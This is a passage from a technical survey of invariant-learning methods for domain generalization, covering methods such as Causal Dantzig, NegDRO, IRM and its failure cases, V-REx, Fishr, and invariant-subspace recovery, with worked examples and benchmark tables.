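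The method recovers the causal model only if the identification condition holds and every cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables. Suppose Y is the sum of X1, X2 and noise, both causes have variance 1, and their correlation ρ differs between domains. Regressing Y on either cause alone gives a coefficient of 1 + ρ, which also differs between domains, so k = 1 penalizes both causes and k = 2 is needed. A small k is enough if the causes fall into small groups that are uncorrelated with each other in every domain, or if no domain changes anything that affects Y, directly or indirectly.

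Searching only sets up to a maximum size always works if that maximum is at least the number of causes, but the number of sets to check rises steeply as the maximum grows. With 100 variables, there are 5,050 sets of one or two variables and nearly 2 × 10¹³ sets of ten or fewer. No fixed maximum works for all the instances built from 3SAT, because their only invariant sets grow with the formula.

### Domains that differ only by added noise

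Another way to avoid the search is to assume more about how the domains arise. Under additive interventions, the equations are linear and identical in every domain, and the domains differ only in random disturbances added to the variables other than Y. These disturbances are uncorrelated with the noise that all the domains share. An example from Wang and colleagues shows what this makes possible:

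- X1 ← noise
- Y ← X1 + noise
- X2 ← Y + noise

The noise in Y has variance 1. Suppose the noise in X1 and X2 has variance 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second.

Causal Dantzig, a method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the fact that each variable's covariance with the noise in Y is the same in both domains. Here it is 0 for X1 and 1 for X2. Subtracting the least-squares equations of one domain from those of the other removes these covariances and leaves

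- 3b₁ + 3b₂ = 3
- 3b₁ + 6b₂ = 3

The solution is b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, which is the causal model, and finding it requires no search. The method also works when an unmeasured variable affects both Y and its causes. But it works only if the equations have a unique solution, which they do not when some variable receives no disturbance in any domain.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2021, is related to instrumental variables, the econometric technique of using variation in a cause that comes from a source unrelated to the noise in Y. The source of variation is called the anchor. If the anchor is the domain label, the method splits each residual into the average for its domain and the deviation from that average. It then minimizes

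(mean squared deviation) + γ × (mean squared domain average)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method pushes the average residual in every domain toward zero, as an instrumental-variable regression would. An intermediate γ protects against mean shifts that resemble those seen in training, up to a size that γ determines. The problem is convex and quick to solve, but domain labels supply only one equation per domain, too few to determine the coefficients when there are many variables. In the example above, where the domains differ in variance and every mean is zero, anchor regression returns the least-squares fit.

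DRIG, by Shen and colleagues, uses differences in variance as well as in means. It requires a reference domain with weaker disturbances than all the others, and it penalizes the extra error in the other domains relative to the reference. The reference domain makes the objective convex.

Wang and colleagues drop the reference domain. Their method, negative-weight distributionally robust optimization (NegDRO), minimizes the largest weighted sum of the domains' squared errors. The weights add up to 1, but each can be as low as −γ. With m domains, this is the same as minimizing

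R_max + γm(R_max − R_mean)

where R_max is the largest mean squared error in any domain and R_mean is the average over domains. A large γ pushes the errors in all the domains towards the same value.

In the example, a domain whose noise in X1 and X2 has variance s gives an error of

(1 − b₂)² + s[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²]

The errors for s = 1 and s = 4 are equal only if the term in square brackets is zero, which means b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. For finite γ, the method gives X2 a coefficient of 1/(5 + 3γ). That is 0.2 at γ = 0 and about 0.015 at γ = 20, compared with 0.29 for least squares on the pooled data.

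Although the negative weights can make the objective non-convex, Wang and colleagues prove that, for large γ, every stationary point (where the gradient is zero) lies close to the causal coefficients, so gradient descent should not stop at a poor solution. Let x be the difference between a candidate and the causal coefficients. The part of the error that is linear in x is the same in every domain, so only quadratic terms matter as γ grows. The maximum of several quadratic expressions in x equals half the dot product of x and the gradient of this maximum. Where the gradient is zero, the maximum must therefore be zero. But if the disturbances are varied enough, the maximum is positive for every x except 0, so x must be 0.

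Domains are "varied enough" when the average disturbance in one group of them is stronger in every direction than the average in another group. Two domains are enough if the second adds independent noise to every variable. In the previous section's example with the unmeasured cause H, only X1 changed, so NegDRO with a large γ returns coefficients close to −0.5 and 1.5, the same misleading answer as EILLS. If the second domain also added noise to X2, NegDRO would approach the correct coefficients, 0 and 1.

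Wang and colleagues show that if no unmeasured cause affects both Y and the other variables, it can be enough to disturb the direct effects of Y, provided that those disturbances are uncorrelated with any others. But the accuracy guarantees are weak. Under the full condition, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. Under the relaxed condition, the error shrinks as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can reach n^(−1/2) in this setting.

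Wang and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with four domains, 5,000 observations per domain and between 5 and 120 variables. With up to 20 variables, EILLS was more accurate than NegDRO. With more variables, EILLS did not finish in the time allowed, and only NegDRO came close to the causal coefficients. Causal Dantzig and DRIG did well with five variables but failed with more, because the additional variables were never disturbed. The simulated domains followed the additive model that NegDRO assumes, so the test does not show how accurate NegDRO is when that model is wrong.

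### Tests on share prices and weather

Gu and colleagues compared their method with several of these on real data, using k = 2. The first task was to predict the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, from the same-day returns of 99 other large companies and the previous-day returns of all 100. They used two 100-day periods as training domains, the next 200 days for tuning, and four later 100-day periods for testing. The table gives the lowest R² in any test period, averaged over 100 random subsamples of the training days. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting zero.

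| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
|---|---|---|
| IGR | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| PCMCI+ (causal discovery for time series) | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression / lasso | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

IGR was the only method with a positive score for both companies, though it explained little of the variation. Anchor regression could not do better than the lasso because Gu and colleagues had subtracted the mean of every variable within each domain. This removes the differences between domain means, which anchor regression relies on when the domain label is the anchor.

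The second task was to predict four properties of the atmosphere, such as air temperature and surface pressure, from the previous seven days of measurements in 60 regions. The training domains were the years 1950 and 2000, and the test year was 2020. IGR had the lowest error for all four properties, but its error was only 2.5% to 3.4% lower than that of anchor regression, the next best method. For each property, this difference was smaller than the standard deviation of IGR's error across the 100 subsamples.

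## Training a feature map with an invariance penalty

When the input is an image, the feature map is usually a neural network, and there is no list of subsets to search. Gradient descent trains the network, so the objective has to include invariance as a differentiable term, usually a penalty added to the loss. IRM is the best-known method of this kind.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues start from an exact problem with two levels. Let w be the classifier on top of the feature map Φ, and w∘Φ the predictor that applies Φ and then w. IRM chooses Φ and w to

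minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to the condition that, in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the mean of Y given the features. One classifier can therefore be best everywhere only if that mean is the same in every domain, for all feature values that the domains share. When Y has two classes, this is the condition on P(Y | Φ(X)).

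Checking the condition for a single Φ means training a separate classifier in each domain, which is too slow to repeat at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that measures how far w is from the best classifier in each domain. They work with linear classifiers and squared error.

If the penalty is the squared distance between w and the domain's best coefficients, gradient descent can move away from the right answer. Suppose that X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, with noise of variance 10 in X1 and Y and variance 1 in X2. Let the features be X1 and cX2, and let w = (1, 0). The right answer is c = 0, where the distance is zero. At c = 0.1, the best coefficient on the second feature is about 9, to compensate for the small c, and the squared distance is 83. At c = 1 the squared distance is only 1.7, so gradient descent from c = 0.1 would increase c.

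A better measure averages the product of each feature and the prediction error, squares each average, and sums the squares. It is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier. In the example it equals 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches 0.

This measure has a loophole. Dividing the features by 100 and multiplying w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. They also prove that, for linear predictors, Φ can output a single number and w can be the number 1 without changing which predictors qualify. The result is IRMv1, the practical version of IRM:

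minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λgₑ²], where gₑ is the derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1

Here Φ(x) is the prediction, and gₑ shows whether multiplying all the predictions by the same factor would lower the loss in domain e. If the loss is half the squared error, gₑ is the mean of Φ(X)·(Φ(X) − Y). Squaring an estimate of gₑ from one batch would overstate the penalty, because it also squares the sampling noise. In practice, one multiplies estimates of gₑ from two separate batches in the same domain.

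### One ellipsoid for each domain

For a linear predictor v·X and squared error, the condition gₑ = 0 has a simple shape. Let M be the matrix of mean products of the inputs in domain e, and let b be the least-squares coefficients there. Then gₑ = 0 means vᵀMv = vᵀMb, or equivalently

(v − b/2)ᵀM(v − b/2) = ¼ bᵀMb

This is an ellipsoid that passes through the origin and b and is centred halfway between them. The ellipsoids of all the domains meet at the origin, which is the predictor that always outputs zero. They also meet at the causal coefficients if the noise in Y is uncorrelated with Y's causes.

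Each domain gives one equation, and the causal predictor is usually only one of many solutions that satisfy all of them. With d inputs and m domains, there are m equations in d unknowns, so the solutions typically form a surface of dimension d − m. With 100 inputs and two domains, the causal predictor is a single point on a 98-dimensional surface, and minimizing the objective gives the point on that surface with the lowest training loss. The surface can also consist of several disconnected pieces, in which case the result of gradient descent depends on where it starts.

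Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM generalizes to new domains if there are enough sufficiently different training domains, with the required number growing with the number of inputs. In their simulations, IRMv1 worked well with fewer domains than the theorem requires. With 20 inputs, three domains and 1,000 observations per domain, it estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, including some with an unmeasured common cause.

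### A counterexample with two bits

With two inputs, the ellipsoids are ellipses and one can find every intersection by hand. Take the two-bit example, and let a be the mean of X1·Y and b the mean of X2·Y. By symmetry, it is enough to consider predictors of the form v₁X1 + v₂X2. The condition for one domain is

v₁² + v₂² + 2ab·v₁v₂ = a·v₁ + b·v₂

Only b differs between the domains. Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's leaves 2a·v₁v₂ = v₂, which has two kinds of solution:

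- v₂ = 0, and v₁ is either 0 or a
- v₁ = 1/(2a), and v₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²)

In the original example, X1 agrees with Y 75% of the time, so a = 0.5. The second line then requires v₂² = −½, which is impossible. The only remaining solutions are the zero predictor and X1/2, and X1/2 has the lower training loss. Exact IRM and the scalar condition gₑ = 0 therefore both select X1/2, the invariant predictor described earlier. It ignores X2 and has a test loss of 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

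Kamath and colleagues show that the scalar version fails after a small change to the numbers. Suppose X1 is flipped relative to Y 10% of the time, and X2 is flipped 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% at test. Now a = 0.8, and the second line gives two more solutions, with v₁ = 0.625 and v₂ = ±0.33. The one with positive v₂ has the lowest training loss of all the solutions.

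| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Loss in the two training domains | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Scalar version of IRM | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the outputs they list for it imply 0.30. The scalar version relies on the spurious bit more than ERM does. Strengthening the IRMv1 penalty moves the solution smoothly from the ERM row to the scalar row, so in this case a stronger penalty makes the predictor worse.

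*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) explains the cause. For squared error, exact IRM requires that whenever the predictor outputs some value, the mean of Y equals that value. The scalar condition requires only that the errors, weighted by the output, average to zero. In the test domain, the two bits agree 18% of the time. When they agree, Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, yet the predictor outputs 0.96 or −0.96. When they conflict, Y nearly always matches X1, but the output is only 0.29 in X1's direction. The predictor is far too confident when the bits agree and far too cautious when they conflict, and the weighted errors cancel exactly.

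More domains of the same kind do not help, because the scalar condition is linear in the flip rate of X2, so a predictor that satisfies it in two domains satisfies it in all of them. Kamath and colleagues show that the scalar version finds the right predictor only if the average flip rate over the training domains is between about 29% and 71%. The extra solutions exist when the causal feature X1 is a reliable predictor of Y, agreeing with it more than about 85% of the time or less than about 15%.

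All three trained predictors in the table have the same sign as X1, so they are right 90% of the time in every domain, and accuracy alone does not reveal the failure.

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which X1 and X2 can each be −1, 0 or +1, and each gives an invariant predictor on its own. X1 is zero a third of the time in every domain, but the share of zeros in X2 varies. If X2 is rarely zero in the training domains, IRM selects the predictor based on X2. In a domain where X2 is almost always zero, that predictor is no better than a constant, although the mean of Y given X2 has not changed.

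### Small samples and the zero predictor

Kamath and colleagues also test what happens when the domains' probabilities are slightly off, as estimates from data would be, rather than known exactly. They use three training domains. X1 is flipped 25% of the time in all of them, and X2 is flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. At these rates, the three ellipses meet at the origin and at X1/2. After they change these rates by at most half a percentage point, the ellipses meet only at the origin, so the zero predictor is the only solution.

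IRMv1 tolerates such errors when λ is moderate, because it only penalizes violations. As λ increases, its solution stays close to the right one and then jumps to zero. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but do not derive the rate.

A strong penalty can trap gradient descent near zero even with exact probabilities. Consider only predictors of the form s·X1 in the original example, where the best value of s is 0.5. The IRMv1 objective for each domain is then

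½(1 + s²) − ½s + λs²(s − ½)²

For λ below 16, the only minimum is at s = 0.5. Above 16, a second minimum appears close to zero. At λ = 100, this second minimum is at s = 0.01, and gradient descent ends there from any starting point below s = 0.24. The penalty alone is zero at both s = 0 and s = 0.5 and rises between them. When λ is large, this barrier is too steep for the ordinary loss to overcome.

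### How strong a penalty, and when to apply it

These traps are a reason to train with little or no penalty at first, so that the network has useful features before the penalty takes effect. In their experiments with coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues kept λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 steps, then raised it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000.

Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 often drove networks to the zero predictor even when the penalty began late in training. In a linear problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, they ran gradient descent with a strong penalty from several starting points, and most runs did not reach the invariant predictor.

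They had more success with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds, for each constraint, a term that accumulates past violations, allowing a moderate penalty strength of about 10. On the coloured digits, it raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66%. On a second version, in which both the digit and the colour matched the label more often in training, accuracy rose from 52% to 91%. But the test loss in the second version was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so the IRMv1 network probably still used colour.

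λ is hard to choose because the loss and the penalty conflict. In the original two-bit example, the average training loss is 0.22 for ERM and 0.375 for the invariant predictor. Held-out data from the same domains would show the same gap, so ordinary validation would select λ = 0. In the simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of their three training domains to choose λ. For the coloured digits, they chose the network with the best worst-case accuracy across all training and test domains, which uses information about the test domain that a real user would not have.

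Kamath and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with 100 random settings for each method. With squared error, IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective at a fixed large λ, its test loss was notably worse than the zero predictor's. They knew of no principled way to choose λ. On a coloured-digit version of their counterexample, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed colour and shape separately, as in the two-bit model.

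### Other quantities to penalize

**Differences in risk.** V-REx (Krueger et al., 2021) penalizes the variance of the risks Rₑ across domains. For the predictor v₁X1 + v₂X2, this variance is v₂²(1 − a·v₁)² times the variance of b. It is zero if v₂ = 0 or v₁ = 1/a, and v₂ = 0 gives the lower training loss. A strong V-REx penalty therefore gives the right predictor in both two-bit examples, including the one where the scalar version of IRM fails. But unlike IRM, V-REx penalizes the causal predictor if the noise in Y varies across domains, because the risks then differ.

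GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with the highest risk, but it doesn't penalize differences between them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimizing the worst training risk amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the risks. In the original two-bit example, X2 agrees with Y at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the training domains, so the predictor still relies on X2.

**Differences in gradients.** Fishr, by Rame and colleagues, compares gradients for individual examples. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, set out its penalty in three steps:

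1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the final classifier.
2. Within each domain, compute the variance of each component of this gradient.
3. Penalize the variance of these variances across domains, averaged over the components.

If X2 is the only feature, the gradient for one example is a constant minus X2·Y, and its variance is 1 − b². This variance is 0.36 in the first training domain of the original example and 0.64 in the second, so the penalty is positive. If X1 is the only feature, the variance is 0.75 in both domains and the penalty is zero. A related method, IGA, compares the gradients of the domains' average losses instead of the spread of gradients within each domain.

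**Differences in the output given the label.** Huh and Baidya replace IRM's condition with one on the features given Y, much like the class-conditional matching described earlier. Their practical version, MRI-v1, requires Φ(X)·Y to have the same mean in every domain. For the two bits, a·v₁ + b·v₂ can be constant across domains only if v₂ = 0. The constraint is linear, so there are no extra solutions and no trap at zero. On the coloured digits with an ordinary penalty, MRI-v1 reached 63% test accuracy, compared with 23% for IRMv1. However, it relies on a stronger assumption, that the class frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features do not change between domains.

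**Information in the features.** Information-bottleneck IRM, by Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, keeps IRM's condition and also limits how much information the features carry, to remove spurious features that the invariance condition alone would allow. The method did significantly worse than MRI-v1 in Huh and Baidya's test on images with a spurious texture.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a game between domains. Each domain has its own classifier, and the prediction comes from the ensemble of all of them. As *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) describes the game, each domain changes its own contribution to the ensemble to minimize its own risk. The domains take turns until none can lower its risk by changing its contribution again, which is a Nash equilibrium. If each domain can change the ensemble freely, an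 equilibrium exists only when the same ensemble is best for every domain, as IRM requires.

Suppose the ensemble is the average of two classifiers. With X1 as the feature, the best coefficient is 0.5 in both training domains, so the game converges to that value. With X2, the best coefficient is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other. Each classifier's update moves the average back to the best value for its own domain, so the two classifiers drift apart without limit. In experiments, the method of Ahuja and colleagues matched or exceeded the accuracy of the original IRM method, with much less variation between runs.

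### Eliminating a shortcut or shrinking it

These penalties behave differently as λ increases. Wang and colleagues explain the differences with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions such as a magnet losing its magnetization at a critical temperature. The theory expands the magnet's energy in powers of the magnetization. The magnetization is small near the transition, so the lowest powers determine what happens. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a network's reliance on a shortcut, a spurious feature that helps in training. This reliance is small when suppression works.

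Their basic model has one feature. Let w be the strength with which the feature map passes it on, and θ the classifier's weight on it. The network's reliance on the feature is β = wθ. Apart from a constant, the objective is

−a·wθ + ½m(wθ)² + ½μ(w² + θ²) + penalty

Here a is the mean product of the feature and Y, m is the mean square of the feature, and μ is the strength of weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Let γ measure how much the feature varies across domains, in whatever respect the penalty registers. The two basic penalties lead to different values of |β| after training:

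- With the quadratic penalty ½λγw², |β| = (|a| − √(μ(μ + λγ)))/m, or zero if this is negative.
- With the quartic penalty ½λγ(wθ)², |β| = (|a| − μ)/(m + λγ), as long as |a| exceeds μ.

The quadratic penalty eliminates the feature once λ reaches the threshold

λ* = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

The quartic penalty shrinks β but does not bring it to zero at any finite λ, because the benefit a·wθ is second-order when w and θ are both small. A second-order penalty can outweigh that benefit, but a fourth-order penalty is negligible by comparison, so the feature always starts to grow.

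The threshold is 1.05 when a = 0.5, m = 2.25, μ = 0.2 and γ = 1, values that Wang and colleagues use in one of their tests.

| λ | \|β\| with the quadratic penalty | \|β\| with the quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Each feature has its own threshold for λ. A quadratic penalty can remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature if λ is above the shortcut's threshold and below the stable feature's. No such λ exists if the shortcut has the higher threshold, which may happen when the shortcut is strongly predictive and varies little between domains, while the stable feature is weakly predictive and varies somewhat.

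Wang and colleagues expand the published objectives in the same way. Matching the features' means and IGA both give quadratic penalties. Fishr and matching covariances alone give quartic penalties, as does V-REx if a predictor that always outputs zero has the same risk in every domain. GroupDRO can leave a constant level of reliance on the shortcut, and domain-adversarial training can be unstable.

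IRMv1's lowest-order term is also quartic, but it depends on the average of a² over the domains rather than on how much a varies between them. The penalty therefore acts on stable features too, which is consistent with the collapse to zero described above. Its higher-order terms can make reliance on a shortcut change direction or drop suddenly as λ increases.

The threshold formula applies only to differences that the penalty measures. In the two-bit example, X2 has mean zero in every domain, so a penalty on feature means has γ = 0, and no value of λ removes X2.

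### Tests of the threshold

Wang and colleagues first checked the formulas on simulated features. They estimated thresholds from trained models, without using the predicted values to choose or fit the data. Of 52 settings, 28 gave enough usable points for an estimate. In the 20 they plotted, the estimates tracked the predictions. With quadratic penalties, training also slowed near the threshold, as the theory predicts, so stopping early there can leave more of the shortcut than the formula implies.

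They then trained networks with one to three hidden layers on a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features. The distinction between eliminating and shrinking persisted, but the thresholds depended on the architecture. With 256 examples per domain, chance differences made the stable feature appear to have a varying mean, so mean matching damaged it at lower values of λ than with 8,192 examples.

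The hardest test was to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped. The shortcut was a bright marker in one corner, whose relation to the label reversed at test. The table gives the network's response to the marker relative to ERM, and two AUC scores. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The digit score uses the labels before flipping and averages out the marker. The test score uses the labels after flipping, so even perfect digit recognition would score only 0.75.

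| Images in the four domains | Method | λ | Marker response | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | ERM | – | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Identical | Mean matching | 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Identical | V-REx | 3 × 10⁴ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Identical | Fishr | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | – | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 10³ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
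| Different | Fishr | 10⁶ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr | 10⁷ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every domain contained the same digit images, so that only the marker differed, all three penalties came close to the best possible score. When each domain had different images, as in any real dataset, they did little better than guessing. These domains also had only a quarter as many images each, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sample size from that of the mismatch between images. Raising the Fishr penalty from 10⁶ to 10⁷ almost removed the response to the marker but also damaged digit recognition, so the test score stayed about the same. Useful values of λ range from a thousand to thirty million, so a setting that works for one method or dataset is a poor guide to the setting for another.

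In a final simulation, two features each vary between domains, but their sum does not, because the same background is added to one and subtracted from the other. Penalizing each feature separately destroyed the useful sum along with the shortcut. A penalty that accounted for how the two features vary together kept the sum and suppressed the shortcut, but Wang and colleagues had to supply the true pattern of variation. They note that data from finitely many training domains do not determine this pattern without further assumptions.

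## How many domains are needed, and what if they are unlabelled

In the two-bit example, two domains are enough to expose the spurious feature, because it is the only one and its relation to the target changes between them. With several spurious features, a change in one can cancel a change in another, so some combination of them may look stable in every training domain even though none is stable alone.

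### A stable sum of unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many domains IRM needs in a Gaussian model. Each example has a label Y of +1 or −1, some invariant features and d spurious features. Given Y, the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious features have means μₑY and a shared variance σₑ², where μₑ and σₑ² depend on the domain e. The learner has unlimited data from each domain but sees the features only in scrambled form, as with pixels.

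If a Gaussian feature has mean mY and variance v, and the classes are equally common, the log-odds that Y = +1 are 2m/v times the feature. The same classifier is therefore best in every domain when 2m/v is constant. Take one invariant feature, C, and two spurious ones, S1 and S2, all independent given Y:

- C has mean Y and variance 4 in every domain.
- In the first domain, S1 has mean Y and S2 has mean 0, both with variance 1.
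- In the second domain, S1 has mean 0 and S2 has mean 2Y, both with variance 2.
- In the third domain, S1 and S2 both have mean Y and variance 1.

| Feature | 2m/v in the first domain | Second domain | Third domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| S1 + S2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the learner has only the first two domains, S1 + S2 satisfies IRM's condition. A predictor based on C alone is right 69% of the time. One that also uses the sum is right 81% of the time in the first domain and 87% in the second, so IRM selects it. In a copy of the second domain where the means of S1 and S2 have the opposite sign, this predictor is right 25% of the time. A predictor that uses only the sum is right 76% and 84% of the time in the two training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such purely spurious predictors can beat the invariant one, and argue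 that this is more likely when there are far fewer domains than spurious features.

Counting equations shows when this can happen. A weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights a, looks stable if the same constant k satisfies a·μₑ = kσₑ² in every domain. This gives one linear equation per domain in d unknown weights. If there are at most d domains and their means are linearly independent, a solution with non-zero k always exists. In the example, the first two domains require a₁ = k and 2a₂ = 2k. Both hold when a₁ = a₂ = k. The third requires a₁ + a₂ = k, so all three equations hold only if k = 0.

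For linear scrambling, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d domains. They derive similar results for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM. They tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. When the spurious correlations reversed, IRM did about as badly as ERM with up to six domains, and far better with more than six. But training was unstable and often gave the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

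The proof has a gap when there are exactly d + 1 domains, because one of the conditions it uses to exclude degenerate sets of domains can never hold with d + 1. Suppose C has mean Y and variance 1, and a single spurious feature S has mean Y and variance 2 in one domain and mean 3Y and variance 5 in the other. Alone, S has 2m/v equal to 1 and 1.2, so it looks unstable. But C + S gives 4/3 in both domains and predicts Y correctly 88% and 95% of the time, compared with 84% for C. IRM therefore selects a predictor that uses S, even with two domains and only one spurious feature. With d + 2 domains, such solutions exist only by coincidence.

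### When the scrambling is nonlinear

Extra domains help less if the feature map can be any nonlinear function. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a map that behaves differently near the training data and far from it:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around the mean of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of that class's examples.
2. For inputs inside any ball, output only the invariant features.
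3. For inputs outside every ball, output all the features.
4. On top of this map, use the classifier that ERM would choose for the full set of features.

This predictor matches the best invariant one on almost all training examples. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, balls of radius 14 leave out at most about four examples in a million. The IRM penalty is roughly proportional to the square of that share, so it is tiny. The few examples outside the balls can even improve the map's IRM objective, because the ERM predictor has a lower training loss on them.

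If a new domain's means are far enough from all the training means, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed in that domain, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a map exists, but they do not show that gradient descent would find it, and the map has to change abruptly at the edge of the training data. Still, the training objective does not rule it out, and a learner would need exponentially many examples to distinguish it from the invariant predictor. Adding domains only adds more balls, and they argue that the problem disappears only when the training domains roughly cover the space of possible domains, in which case ERM should do just as well.

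### Recovering the invariant subspace

The linear threshold is a limit of IRM's condition, and the same data can support a better method. In the Gaussian model, the distribution of the invariant features given Y is also the same in every domain, and that is a stronger condition. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use it in two algorithms for linear scrambling. The first, ISR-Mean, compares class means:

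1. In each domain, average the inputs of all examples with Y = +1.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these averages, to find the directions in which they vary.
3. Discard those directions and keep the rest.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the pooled data, using only the directions kept.

In the three-domain example, the averages of (C, S1, S2) are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1). The differences between these averages span the plane of S1 and S2, so the algorithm keeps only C. With just the first two domains, it would also keep 2·S1 + S2, whose average is 2 in both. For d spurious features, the algorithm needs d + 1 domains, and no domain's spurious mean can be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. Unlike IRM, it works in the example with two domains and a single spurious feature.

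ISR-Cov needs only two domains, however large d is. It computes the covariance matrix of the inputs with Y = +1 in each domain, subtracts one matrix from the other, and keeps the directions in which the difference is zero. Between the first two domains of the example, the variances of S1 and S2 both rise by 1 and that of C does not change, so only C remains. This depends on the assumption that all the spurious features share one variance, so that a single change in it is enough to detect them all. If the variance of S2 had stayed the same, ISR-Cov would have kept S2.

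Both algorithms avoid IRM's non-convex optimization, but real images are not linear in their latent features. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the algorithms to features from the hidden layers of trained networks, replacing only the final classifier. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds as land or water species, and the domain is the background. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and the domain is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are logically related, and the domain is whether negation words are present. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the worst combination of class and domain.

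| Dataset | ERM | ERM features with ISR-Mean | ERM features with ISR-Cov | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 | 88.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

The gains over ERM are large for a change that takes so little extra work, but GroupDRO, which trains the whole network with the domain labels, did better on all three datasets. The test sets contain the same kinds of background, gender and wording as the training sets, so these results measure performance on rare combinations rather than on new domains.

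More classes can make up for fewer domains. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) shows that with k classes and d spurious features, the method based on means needs d/k + 1 domains, rounded up. Each class supplies its own set of differences between domains, so 100 spurious features and ten classes need 11 domains. In the two-class model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, the requirement does not fall to about d/2 + 1, because the class means are mirror images and the second class adds no new differences.

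### Matching covariances in rounds

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop the assumption of a shared variance. The spurious features in each domain can have any covariance matrix, plus a random one that differs from domain to domain. IRM can still fail with d domains or fewer, but their algorithm needs a number of domains that grows only with the logarithm of d:

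1. Split the domains into small groups.
2. Using one group, find the largest set of directions in which the covariances within each class match across the group's domains. Discard the other directions.
3. Repeat with a fresh group until only as many directions remain as there are invariant features.
4. Train a classifier on what remains.

Counting equations also shows why repeated halving needs fewer domains. To go directly from D directions to r, a learner must choose r × D numbers, and each domain supplies about r × r equations, so the learner needs more than D/r domains. With 1,000 directions and 10 invariant features, that means more than 100 domains. Halving the number of directions takes only a few domains, and seven halvings are enough to go from 1,000 to about 10. Using a fresh group of domains for each halving matters because a spurious direction that happens to match in one group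 is unlikely to match in the next.

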